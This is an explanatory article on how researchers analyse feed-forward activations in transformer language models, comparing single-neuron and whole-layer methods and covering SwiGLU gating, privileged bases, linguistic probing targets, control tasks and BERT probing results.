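# Individual neurons or the whole layer: two ways to analyse feed-forward activations in language models

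## What feed-forward activations are and the two ways of studying them

A language model such as BERT or Llama 3 is a stack of blocks that share one design. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, updates that list in every block, and uses the final version to predict a missing or following word. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately and which many papers call the MLP. Both layers add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, which is passed from block to block.

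Feed-forward layers hold well over half of a typical model's parameters, so much of what a model has learned about language is presumably stored in them. Researchers look for this knowledge in the activations, the numbers a layer computes between its input and output. Some study one neuron at a time and find, for example, that a particular neuron's activation rises on plural nouns. Others treat all of a layer's activations as one vector and try to establish what information it holds, regardless of which neurons carry it.

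Researchers have gone back and forth on which is better. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual history, in which early studies found neurons that matched recognisable concepts, later ones kept finding neurons that responded to unrelated things, and much of the field moved on to features learned from the layer as a whole. The paper, which reports work done at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for returning to individual neurons. Some of this disagreement is about which numbers to measure, because "neuron" has had at least three meanings in the literature.

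### The arithmetic of the layer

Write x for the vector that enters the layer at one token, and ignore the constant bias terms, which many recent models leave out anyway. The classic feed-forward layer computes

h = f(W_in x)

m = W_out h

W_in is a matrix with one row per neuron, so each neuron first computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The function f then acts on each sum separately. In the original transformer, f was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. The entries of h are the neurons' activations, and h is the activation vector. W_out maps h to a vector m of the same size as x, and the model adds m to the residual stream.

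Many current open models use a different first step. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out layers with two input maps whose results the layer multiplies together, neuron by neuron. The variant that caught on, SwiGLU, is

h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

m = W_down h

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, Swish(z) = z·σ(z), and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. (W_down is W_out under another name.) Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly nothing, so the first factor works as a gate on the second. The design needs three matrices in place of two, and to keep the comparison fair Shazeer cut the hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. The error on held-out text (log-perplexity) still fell, from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The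 Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), a more recent attempt at an explanation, lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have adopted SwiGLU.

The smallest of the three models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on that family, has 8 billion parameters and 32 blocks. In each block, the vectors x and m have 4,096 entries and h has 14,336, which makes 458,752 neurons across the model. Each block also has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336. Over 32 blocks, these contain 5.6 billion numbers, or about 70% of the model's parameters. The largest Llama 3 model has 6.7 million neurons.

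The last step of the computation has a simple structure that the matrix notation hides. Call the columns of W_out w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ. Then

m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Each neuron has its own vector, fixed after training, and adds a multiple of that vector to the residual stream. The context determines only the multiple. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on context. An activation of 3 on a neuron with a long vector can therefore matter more than an activation of 10 on a neuron with a short one.

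Gating makes the sign of an activation harder to interpret. Suppose the gate input of a neuron is 2 or −2 and its linear input (the entry of W_up x) is 3 or −3. A gate input of 2 gives an activation of 5.3 or −5.3, and a gate input of −2 gives −0.7 or 0.7. So a negative activation can be large enough to matter, and a small positive one can come from two negative inputs. For this reason, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) treat all four sign combinations separately in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons. They found that in some neurons the combinations have quite different functions.

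The sign of a gated activation is a convention. Flipping the sign of a neuron's row in W_up and of its column in W_down changes the sign of the activation but leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the activation has to be interpreted together with the vector it multiplies. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. A full account of a gated neuron has to cover three weight vectors (gate, linear input and output), and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output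 Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons by how similar the output vector is to the other two.

### Why single hidden units have a special status

A vector can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but loses no information, so it isn't obvious why anyone should study the 14,336 entries of h rather than another set of directions in the same space.

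This is because f acts on each entry separately. Suppose two neurons have the weighted sums (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating the axes back gives (1, −1). Because the results differ, adjusting the weights before and after can't compensate for rotating the hidden units. The layer's computation therefore fixes the coordinates of h, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering or rescaling the neurons.

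Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier definition, in which the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes, which here are the individual neurons. A feature may still be spread across several neurons, for instance if the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap (the superposition hypothesis).

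The coordinates of m are not special in this way, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Everything that enters or leaves the residual stream passes through a full matrix. One could therefore rotate the stream and multiply the opposite rotation into all those matrices. Coordinate 17 would then hold completely different numbers, but the model would make the same predictions.

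In practice, this theory fails. Large transformers have a few residual-stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any others. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer. They then trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer takes from or adds to the stream. These models did as well as the ordinary one, and the outliers vanished from the stream. The normalisation step and rounding errors did not explain the outliers, which left the optimiser, Adam, as the most likely cause, because it scales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model and found that they did not appear with plain gradient descent (SGD). Single coordinates of the stream can therefore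 stand out as a side effect of the training rule.

### Hidden units, layer outputs and block outputs

Tigges and colleagues use "neuron" for an entry of h, a hidden unit after the nonlinearity. That is now the common usage, but older work uses the word more loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to one dimension of any component's output, such as the 768 "neurons" that a block of BERT base passes on. None of these is among the 3,072 units in that block's hidden layer. Some studies of circuits (small sets of components that account for a behaviour) follow a third, intermediate usage and record m, the output of the feed-forward layer before it joins the stream.

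Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice matters in Llama 3.1 8B, using subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated the effect of every unit on that preference, kept the units with the highest scores, replaced all the others with their average values, and checked how much of the preference survived. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when using entries of h than when using entries of m. Gemma 2 2B, from another model family, showed a gap of about the same size. The choice also affects where in the model the computation appears to happen. The top-scoring entries of m are concentrated in the last two layers, while those of h are spread over the whole depth.

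This is expected from the sum formula, because a hidden unit adds its vector to all 4,096 output coordinates. Preserving one important hidden unit by keeping output coordinates therefore requires keeping a great many of them. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier circuit studies had used m when they compared "neurons" with learned features. Neurons did badly in those comparisons partly because the values they called neurons were not hidden units.

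Results about whole vectors transfer somewhat better, though only in one direction. A linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations, can do nothing with m that it could not also do with h, because every weighted sum of the entries of m is also a weighted sum of the entries of h. The converse fails. With 14,336 numbers going in and 4,096 coming out, W_out discards at least 10,240 dimensions of h, and a property that is easy to find in h may be gone from m. (This is about what is possible in principle. With limited training data a probe may still do better on the shorter vector.)

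A block's output contains m, but also whatever attention and all the earlier blocks have added. If a probe finds grammatical number in a block's output, that block's feed-forward layer may not have contributed to it.

### Individual neurons and entire layers

Vijayakumar's 2022 paper *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* surveyed what language research had learned from feed-forward activations. A search of major conferences from 2018 to 2022 found only seven papers. Four look for linguistic properties such as parts of speech. Two treat neurons as memory cells, which respond to patterns in text or help the model produce a fact. The seventh shows that the pattern people see in the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can change with the dataset. Vijayakumar found two types of analysis across the seven papers, one of individual neurons and one of all the neurons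 in a feed-forward layer, but no shared metrics for comparing their results.

The division is a sensible starting point, but the seven papers don't fit it neatly, partly because they did not all measure the same objects. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi co-wrote three of them, and their definition of a neuron includes block outputs. The paper on shifting patterns, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, used embeddings from BERT's final layer. Readers of the survey therefore can't assume that all seven papers recorded hidden units.

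The two types of analysis also overlap within a single study. Durrani and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the recorded neurons at once, so its accuracy applies to the whole set. They then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe and retrained it on the top-ranked ones to find how few were enough.

The two approaches can also overlap when a method starts from the whole layer. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a method that factorises a whole layer's activations into features, each of which is a combination of a few neurons that fire together. Each feature is a direction in activation space, as in whole-layer analysis, but it can also be written as a short list of neurons with weights.

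A study is easier to classify if we ask separately what the method takes as input, what the finding is about, and what, if anything, the researchers change inside the model. Here are five of the studies mentioned so far, including the two probing papers and the fact-recall paper from Vijayakumar's seven.

| Study | What goes in | What the finding is about | What the researchers change |
|---|---|---|---|
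| Alammar's part-of-speech probe | all neurons of a layer | the whole layer | nothing |
| Durrani and colleagues' ranking probe | all recorded neurons | a ranked list of neurons | nothing in the model, only the probe's input |
| Dai and colleagues on facts | one neuron at a time | a few neurons per fact | those neurons |
| *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* | all neurons of a layer | weighted combinations of a few neurons | the model's activations, along those combinations |
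| Arora and colleagues | a score for each neuron | a list of neurons | every neuron outside the list |

The subject of the finding seems the best of the three columns to base a label on. An analysis is neuron-level if its finding is about identified neurons, and whole-layer if its finding is about the full activation vector or a direction through it. By this definition, Durrani and colleagues did neuron-level work with a whole-layer tool, and the factorisation method is still borderline. The other two columns still matter because two studies with the same kind of finding can rest on very different evidence.

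### An example with two neurons

Even in a layer with two neurons, the two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose the activations (h₁, h₂) are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2) on three singular nouns, and (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3) on three plural ones.

Neuron 1 has the values 1, 2 and 3 on the singular nouns and 0, 1 and 2 on the plurals. Any threshold misclassifies at least two nouns, so its best score is 4 out of 6. Neuron 2 has the two sets of values swapped, and its best score is also 4. But the difference h₁ − h₂ is 1 on every singular noun and −1 on every plural, so it classifies all six correctly. Both neurons also rise with something unrelated to number, perhaps how common the word is, which is why their sum is 1, 3 and 5 in both groups. Subtracting one neuron from the other cancels this shared part and leaves only the difference due to number.

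In this example, a study of single neurons would find two mediocre number detectors, and a study of the layer would find a perfect one. Both would be correct. Sajjad and colleagues call such a pair "group neurons", as opposed to a "focused" neuron, which handles a concept alone. A linear probe with the weights 1 and −1 would rank the two neurons equally, and a list of top neurons would rightly include both. But the list would omit the minus sign, so it wouldn't show that subtracting one activation from the other gives the perfect detector.

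None of this settles whether the rest of the model uses the difference. The layer's output is h₁w₁ + h₂w₂, and one can rewrite it as

m = ½(h₁ + h₂)(w₁ + w₂) + ½(h₁ − h₂)(w₁ − w₂)

Number enters the residual stream only along w₁ − w₂. If the two output vectors were identical, this difference would be zero, and later layers would receive nothing about number from this layer, even though the probe on h would still score 6 out of 6.

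Suppose instead that the vectors differ and that a later layer treats a noun as singular whenever h₁ − h₂ is above zero. Setting neuron 1 to zero makes the difference 0, −1 and −2 for the singular nouns, so the layer treats all six nouns as plural and gets 3 out of 6 right. Setting neuron 1 to its average, 1.5, gives 4 out of 6. Both edits also change the sum h₁ + h₂, which affects anything in the model that depends on how common the word is. An analyst who works with directions would replace each noun's two activations with their mean, turning (3, 2) into (2.5, 2.5). This completely removes the information about grammatical number and leaves the sums at 1, 3 and 5.

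## Choosing the linguistic knowledge to look for

Grammatical number, the property in the two-neuron example, is easy to study. Every noun there was singular or plural, so it was obvious how to label the data and count the errors. Much of what a model might know about language is harder to label, and nobody has a full list of it. The choice of target determines what data a study needs. It also goes a long way towards deciding whether the study will be about single neurons or a whole layer. The usual pairings are these:

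| Target | Data | Usual unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Word form, part of speech, phrase chunks, CCG supertags (detailed syntactic categories), semantic tags | labelled tokens | whole vector, sometimes followed by a ranking of neurons |
| Agreement between subject and verb | minimal pairs (sentences that differ in one respect) | any component that researchers can intervene on |
| Topic and word meaning | raw text | single neurons |
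| Language identity | raw text in several languages | single neurons |
| Sentence length | raw text | whole vector |
| Facts | cloze prompts (sentences with a blank to fill) | single neurons |

### Labels for individual words

*Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tests verb agreement with the phrase "The secretaries near the cars". The example below adds the verb "have" and five kinds of label, in the layout that Sajjad and colleagues use for a similar example.

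| | The | secretaries | near | the | cars | have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | – | -s | – | – | -s | – |
| Part of speech | DT | NNS | IN | DT | NNS | VBP |
| Chunk | B-NP | I-NP | B-PP | B-NP | I-NP | B-VP |
| CCG supertag | NP/N | N | (NP\NP)/NP | NP/N | N | (S\NP)/NP |
| Semantic tag | DEF | ROL | REL | DEF | CON | ENS |

The suffix row concerns word form, or morphology. A simple program can find many suffixes, but it has to exclude words like "bus", where the "s" does not mark a plural. The part-of-speech tags follow the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated English text. DT is a determiner, NNS a plural noun, IN a preposition, and VBP a present-tense verb that is not third person singular.

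Chunks are short phrases that do not contain one another. The tag B-NP marks the first word of a noun phrase, and I-NP marks any later word in it. The tags for prepositional and verb phrases work the same way. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task* explains that this notation makes it possible to find phrases by classifying words.

Supertags encode more of a sentence's structure. Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) gives each word a category that specifies what it combines with. A slash means that the word takes something on its right, and a backslash means that it takes something on its left. "The" is NP/N because it takes a noun on its right to form a noun phrase. In "the secretaries near the cars", "near" takes "the cars" on its right and "the secretaries" on its left to form a longer noun phrase. "Have" takes an object on its right and a subject on its left to form a sentence.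 Predicting the right supertag for every word is therefore almost as hard as parsing the whole sentence.

In *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (2017), Abzianidze and Bos proposed semantic tags to describe what each word contributes to the meaning across languages. DEF covers definite articles, REL relations such as "in", CON ordinary concepts, ROL roles such as "student" or "victim", and ENS verbs in the simple present. The tags separate some words that the Penn Treebank groups together, such as "no" and "every", which are both determiners there.

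The choice of tag set limits what a study can find. If we change the example to "The secretary near the cars has", only the first two rows of the table change. Chunk tags, supertags and semantic tags are the same for "has" and "have", so even an accurate probe for them reveals nothing about agreement.

The verb "have" raises another difficulty, because the sentence could continue as "have keys" or "have left". Its part of speech is VBP either way, but in "have left" it is an auxiliary, with a different supertag and semantic tag. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so its activations at "have" can reflect the words that follow. In a left-to-right model such as Llama 3, the activations depend only on "have" and the words before it. A probe on them can at best guess the likelier continuation, so its errors would not be evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge of grammar.

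Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained probes for all of these labels except suffixes. Their data had 22 chunk tags, 44 parts of speech, 73 semantic tags and 1,272 supertags. The chunking task had 8,881 training sentences, and each of the others had between 36,000 and 40,000. The chunks and parts of speech come from *Wall Street Journal* articles in the Penn Treebank, and the supertags come from CCGbank, a conversion of the same treebank, so three of the four tasks test models on the prose of one newspaper. About half of the chunks are noun phrases, so a good overall chunking score can hide poor results on rarer types.

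Labels like these suit a probe on the whole activation vector because each token has one correct answer, the probe can combine as many neurons as it needs, and the analyst doesn't have to guess in advance where the information is. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models and found that probing was the dominant method for parts of speech and for parsing. The review attributes this partly to how easily such tasks can be set up as classification, and partly to researchers having studied these properties early, when probing was popular. Researchers who want individual neurons often start from the same labels and rank the neurons afterwards. Durrani and colleagues did this and found that supertags need more neurons than parts of speech.

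### Agreement between subject and verb

An English present-tense verb has to match the number of the main noun in its subject. Other nouns may come between the two and should not affect the verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) calls such a noun an agreement attractor if it has the opposite number from the main noun.

In "The secretaries near the cars have", both nouns are plural, so "cars" is not an attractor. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this sentence right, but it would get "The secretary near the cars" wrong. A good test therefore needs both kinds of sentence. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) pairs sentences such as "The farmer near the parents smiles" with ungrammatical versions ("smile"). A model passes if it gives the grammatical version the higher probability.

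Studies of what happens inside the model usually pair two grammatical sentence openings. Marks and colleagues used pairs that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", and measured the difference between the model's probabilities for "has" and "have". They then estimated how much this difference would change if an activation from one sentence replaced its counterpart in the other. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of the Pythia models, used only nouns and verbs that are a single token in both singular and plural, so that the two sentences align and every activation has an obvious counterpart. It also tested whether circuits found in sentences with a prepositional phrase worked for sentences with a relative clause and for sentences with nothing between subject and verb.

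Agreement suits intervention because it shows up directly in the model's output, for example as "has" or "have". A language model never outputs a supertag, so there is no obvious way to measure how editing its activations affects supertags. A minimal pair also supplies the replacement activation, and nobody has to label any tokens.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the mechanisms behind linguistic behaviour, uses subject-verb agreement as its running example. A model may prefer "The keys are" to "The keys is" because it has memorised common word combinations, so a correct verb doesn't by itself show that the model tracks number. To show that a mechanism tracks number, researchers have to intervene on it and check that it still works with attractors and unfamiliar words.

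### Topics, languages, sentence length and facts

Topics and word meanings are much more open-ended. Dictionaries and word databases cover only some of the groupings that a model might learn, so researchers have mostly run raw text through the model and read the passages that activate a neuron most. Single neurons are convenient for this because each gives one number per token, which researchers can use to sort a large corpus. Vectors of thousands of activations have no such ordering until the analyst picks a direction. Examples in Sajjad and colleagues include a neuron for legal vocabulary and, in an image-captioning model, neurons for electronic goods and salad ingredients.

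Researchers can study language identity using raw text in several languages, without token labels. They can compute how often each neuron is active in each language and keep those active mainly in one or two. According to the 2026 survey, such neurons are concentrated in the early and late layers, and disturbing fewer than 1% of a model's neurons can substantially change the probabilities of its output languages. However, changing them did not reliably improve results on comprehension tasks in low-resource languages, so a neuron that affects which language a model writes in may have little to do with how well the model handles that language.

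Vijayakumar lists sentence length and factual knowledge as non-linguistic targets. Length can be counted without annotation. But it is a property of a sentence, while activations belong to tokens, so the analyst first has to average the activations over the tokens or use the special token that represents the whole sentence in BERT. Length is also worth measuring because sentences with relative clauses tend to be long, so a neuron that responds to length could be mistaken for a relative-clause detector.

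For facts, researchers use prompts such as "The capital of France is ___". The outcome is again the model's own prediction, which makes intervention possible. Dai and colleagues used intervention to test individual neurons. They tried several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that mattered for a sufficient share of them, since a neuron that matters for only one wording may have more to do with the phrasing than the fact.

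### Concepts that no tag set contains

Probes need categories that someone has already named, and a model may not divide up language as linguists do. An analyst who relies on standard categories can miss a concept or describe it wrongly. Suppose a neuron responds to percentages but not to sums of money. The Penn Treebank tags all numerals as CD, so a probe for CD might rank this neuron highly, and the analyst would call it a number neuron.

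In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped tokens by the similarity of their vectors and only afterwards looked for names for the groups. They ran 250,000 news sentences through BERT base and recorded the block outputs (not the feed-forward hidden units) for about 210,000 tokens. In each layer, the clustering algorithm began with every token on its own and repeatedly merged the two groups whose union added least to the spread within groups, until 1,000 clusters remained. One cluster contained decimal numbers from percentages and the nearest cluster contained decimal numbers from amounts of money, so BERT seems to distinguish the two.

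Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the final layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Many clusters mixed several kinds of property. One consisted of hyphenated adjectives, another of superlatives ending in "-est", and clusters of names often combined capital letters with a particular type of person, such as baseball players. One cluster put "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" together with "mothers" and "granny", a grouping by gender stereotype that no standard tag set includes. The annotators produced 174 labels, of which 152 were for meaning, 11 for spelling and similar surface features, 10 for morphology and one for syntax.

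Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 final-layer clusters with existing categories, counting a match when 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same label. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, capitalisation 23%, semantic tags 10%, supertags 9% and chunks 6%. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised their share to 50%. The result depends heavily on how fine the categories are, so the low figure for supertags, of which there are more than a thousand, is not surprising.

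The method may also partly explain the scarcity of syntax. To save memory, the researchers dropped function words such as "the" and every word that occurred more than ten times in the sample. This left mostly rarer content words, names and numbers. Clustering also puts each token in exactly one group, so it can't separate the token's properties. Clusters could therefore mix spelling, grammar and meaning even if BERT encoded the three in separate directions.

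The clusters are still useful as a source of new labels. In a preliminary test, Dalvi and colleagues needed 19 neurons to recognise Muslim names, one of the narrow groups they had discovered, and 74 to recognise the general semantic tag for persons, though the two results came from different data.

### Well-studied and neglected areas

The 2026 survey concentrates on morphosyntax, which includes agreement and word order, and formal semantics, which includes who does what to whom in a sentence. The survey concludes that models reuse some mechanisms across grammatical tasks, which is hard to explain by memorisation alone. But these mechanisms are spread over many components and depend on how frequent the words are, so they don't amount to a grammar of explicit rules. Researchers have studied discourse (how sentences connect) and pragmatics (what speakers mean beyond the literal words) far less.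 Part of the reason is surely that minimal pairs are much easier to write for agreement than for irony.

Coverage of languages is equally uneven. According to the survey, BLiMP, the standard English collection, has 67,000 minimal pairs covering 67 types of construction. A multilingual counterpart covers 101 languages but only two types. Of the papers that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 69% tested only English, and BERT accounted for 30% of the results.

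Even within grammar, researchers have mostly studied parts of speech, agreement, sentence structure and word order. Graichen and colleagues found much less on negation, ellipsis and binding (the rules for what a word like "herself" can refer to). Models also tend to be weaker on these kinds of topics. In the BLiMP results that Graichen and colleagues collected, the median score was above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for binding and for quantifiers such as "fewer than six". Research on mechanisms has thus concentrated on what models do best. Probes would not have revealed this difference in performance, because studies reported success in recovering syntactic information at similar rates for all kinds of phenomena.

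The survey adds that much of the work on mechanisms uses short sentences built from templates, like the one about the secretaries, and that the findings of this work may look more significant than they would in natural text.

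## Testing a whole layer with a probe

A linear probe trained on all of a layer's neurons tests how well their combined activations predict a linguistic label, such as part of speech. Most of the well-known results are several years old and come from BERT and related models. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of such models from 2022 and 11 from 2023. Researchers may have published fewer because they had become more aware of the method's limits.

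### From labelled text to a score for each layer

Suppose the label is part of speech. The analyst takes text in which every word has a tag and runs it through the model, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For each word, the analyst stores the tag and the activation vector h of every layer. BERT base produces twelve such vectors per word, each with 3,072 numbers. If the model splits a word into several tokens, analysts commonly keep the last token's vector.

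The analyst then sets aside part of the data for testing and uses the rest to train a separate linear classifier for each layer. Its formula is

P(k | h) = exp(a_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j · h + b_j)

Here P(k | h) is the probability that the word has tag k, and the sum runs over all tags j. Each tag has its own list of weights a_k, one per neuron, and a constant b_k. The classifier multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and the constant to get a score for the tag. The exponentials turn the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the correct tags as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

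For each test word, the classifier predicts the most probable tag. The layer's accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Comparing accuracies across layers shows roughly where in the model the property is easiest to read.

Researchers keep the classifier simple because a powerful one could learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently powerful classifier with enough data can learn any task from it. High accuracy would then reflect what the classifier had learned, and the layer might have done nothing more than pass on the words.

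### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a linear probe can get some tags right by memorising them word by word. "Dogs", for example, is almost always a plural noun, so a probe that can recognise the word needs only to memorise its tag. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) also notes that a probe may predict grammatical categories as a by-product of word identity.

Hewitt and Liang's solution is a control task. They assign a random tag to each word form and use it for every occurrence of the word. If "dogs" is assigned the preposition tag, for example, it is tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar does not help predict these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The analyst trains a second probe on the random tags and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is called the probe's selectivity.

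In this example, the text contains only nouns and verbs, in equal numbers, and no word can be both. The test set has 100 words, 90 of which also appear in the training data. The table shows how a probe would score on three imaginary layers.

| What the activations reveal | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| only which word it is | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| only whether it is a noun or a verb | 100% | 50% | 50 |
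| both | 100% | 95% | 5 |

In the top row, the probe memorises the tags of the 90 familiar words and guesses the other ten, getting about five right. It does exactly as well on random tags. Its 95% is therefore no evidence that the layer represents grammar, since a lookup table would score the same.

The bottom row shows a weakness of selectivity as a measure. This layer separates nouns from verbs perfectly, but its selectivity is only 5 because the probe can also identify each word. Low selectivity means that memorisation could explain a high accuracy, but it doesn't show that it does.

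Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and is not a transformer. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech but could memorise much more. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units cut control accuracy to 80.6% and part-of-speech accuracy only to 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

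Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but probes on the second were more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would give probes there an advantage unrelated to how well the layer represents parts of speech.

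*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe only memorises each word's tag. The real task also requires using context, so subtracting control-task accuracy from real-task accuracy compares two rather different problems.

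Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which internal states from a chain of written reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control task therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label.

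### Part of speech in BERT's feed-forward neurons

Most early probing of BERT used block outputs. Alammar (2021) instead probed the feed-forward neurons after the GELU nonlinearity and compared them with the block outputs. The paper, *Ecco*, which presents an open-source library for inspecting language models, calls the block outputs hidden states. Alammar knew of no earlier probe that had extracted information about tokens from the feed-forward neurons.

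Alammar used 10,000 tokens from the English part of Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated text, 67% for training and 33% for testing. Alammar trained linear probes for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), tried three learning rates, and reported results for the best one, 0.001. Each layer had separate probes for neurons and block outputs, and for real and random tags. The figures below are averages over five trials, and layers are numbered from 0.

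| Layer | Neurons: accuracy (%) | Neurons: selectivity | Block output: accuracy (%) | Block output: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | – | – | 87.6 | 6.1 |
| 0 | 90.5 | 9.1 | 92.2 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 93.3 | 14.8 | 93.6 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 35.9 | 94.2 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 84.7 | 34.6 | 94.7 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 94.2 | 18.9 | 94.9 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 94.6 | 22.2 | 94.8 | 31.5 |
| 6 | 93.6 | 27.1 | 94.1 | 34.3 |
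| 7 | 92.8 | 31.5 | 93.7 | 36.0 |
| 8 | 91.9 | 34.4 | 92.4 | 37.1 |
| 9 | 90.5 | 35.2 | 91.6 | 37.3 |
| 10 | 88.8 | 36.4 | 90.6 | 37.3 |
| 11 | 87.9 | 36.5 | 89.0 | 36.7 |

Alammar concluded that the neurons encode part of speech about as well as the block outputs do. Outside layers 2 and 3, the neurons score only 0.2 to 1.8 points lower. But they score lower in every layer, even though there are four times as many of them.

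A probe on the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first block) already reaches 87.6% accuracy on real tags, so even the best layer of neurons adds only 7 points. A probe on the last layer's neurons reaches nearly the same accuracy, 87.9%, but has far less opportunity to memorise words. Its control score (accuracy minus selectivity) is 51.4%, compared with 81.5% for the embeddings. It presumably relies more on something closer to grammar.

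In layers 2 and 3, accuracy on the neurons drops to 87.3% and then 84.7%, while accuracy on the block outputs keeps rising. Alammar tentatively suggests that different feed-forward layers encode different subsets of the information, which the model then assembles. But control accuracy on the neurons also falls sharply, from 78.5% in layer 1 to about 50% in layers 2 and 3, and then recovers to 75.3% in layer 4. Since the probe gets worse at both tasks, it may simply have trained badly on layers 2 and 3, for instance because their activations have a different scale. The high selectivity there would then be a side effect of a poor fit.

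### What fine-tuning does to each layer

Models like BERT usually went through a second round of training, called fine-tuning, before being used for a particular task. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) used probes to test how fine-tuning affected the linguistic information in each layer. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training recipe, and XLNet, which learns by predicting words in varying orders.

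They fine-tuned the base version of each model on six tasks from GLUE, a benchmark for language understanding. The tasks were sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI and RTE), matching questions to answers (QNLI), paraphrase (MRPC) and sentence similarity (STS-B). Linear probes predicted parts of speech, chunks and semantic tags from the embeddings and the 12 block outputs, so the results don't concern the feed-forward layers alone.

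In BERT, linguistic information remained intact up to layer 9 for most tasks. Accuracy then fell by an amount that depended on the task, with large drops for SST-2 and QNLI. For MNLI, the decline started earlier, between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the decline began as early as layer 5 and was much larger, at more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. Accuracy was lower than before fine-tuning in every layer of these two models, although the best layers lost less than 2%.

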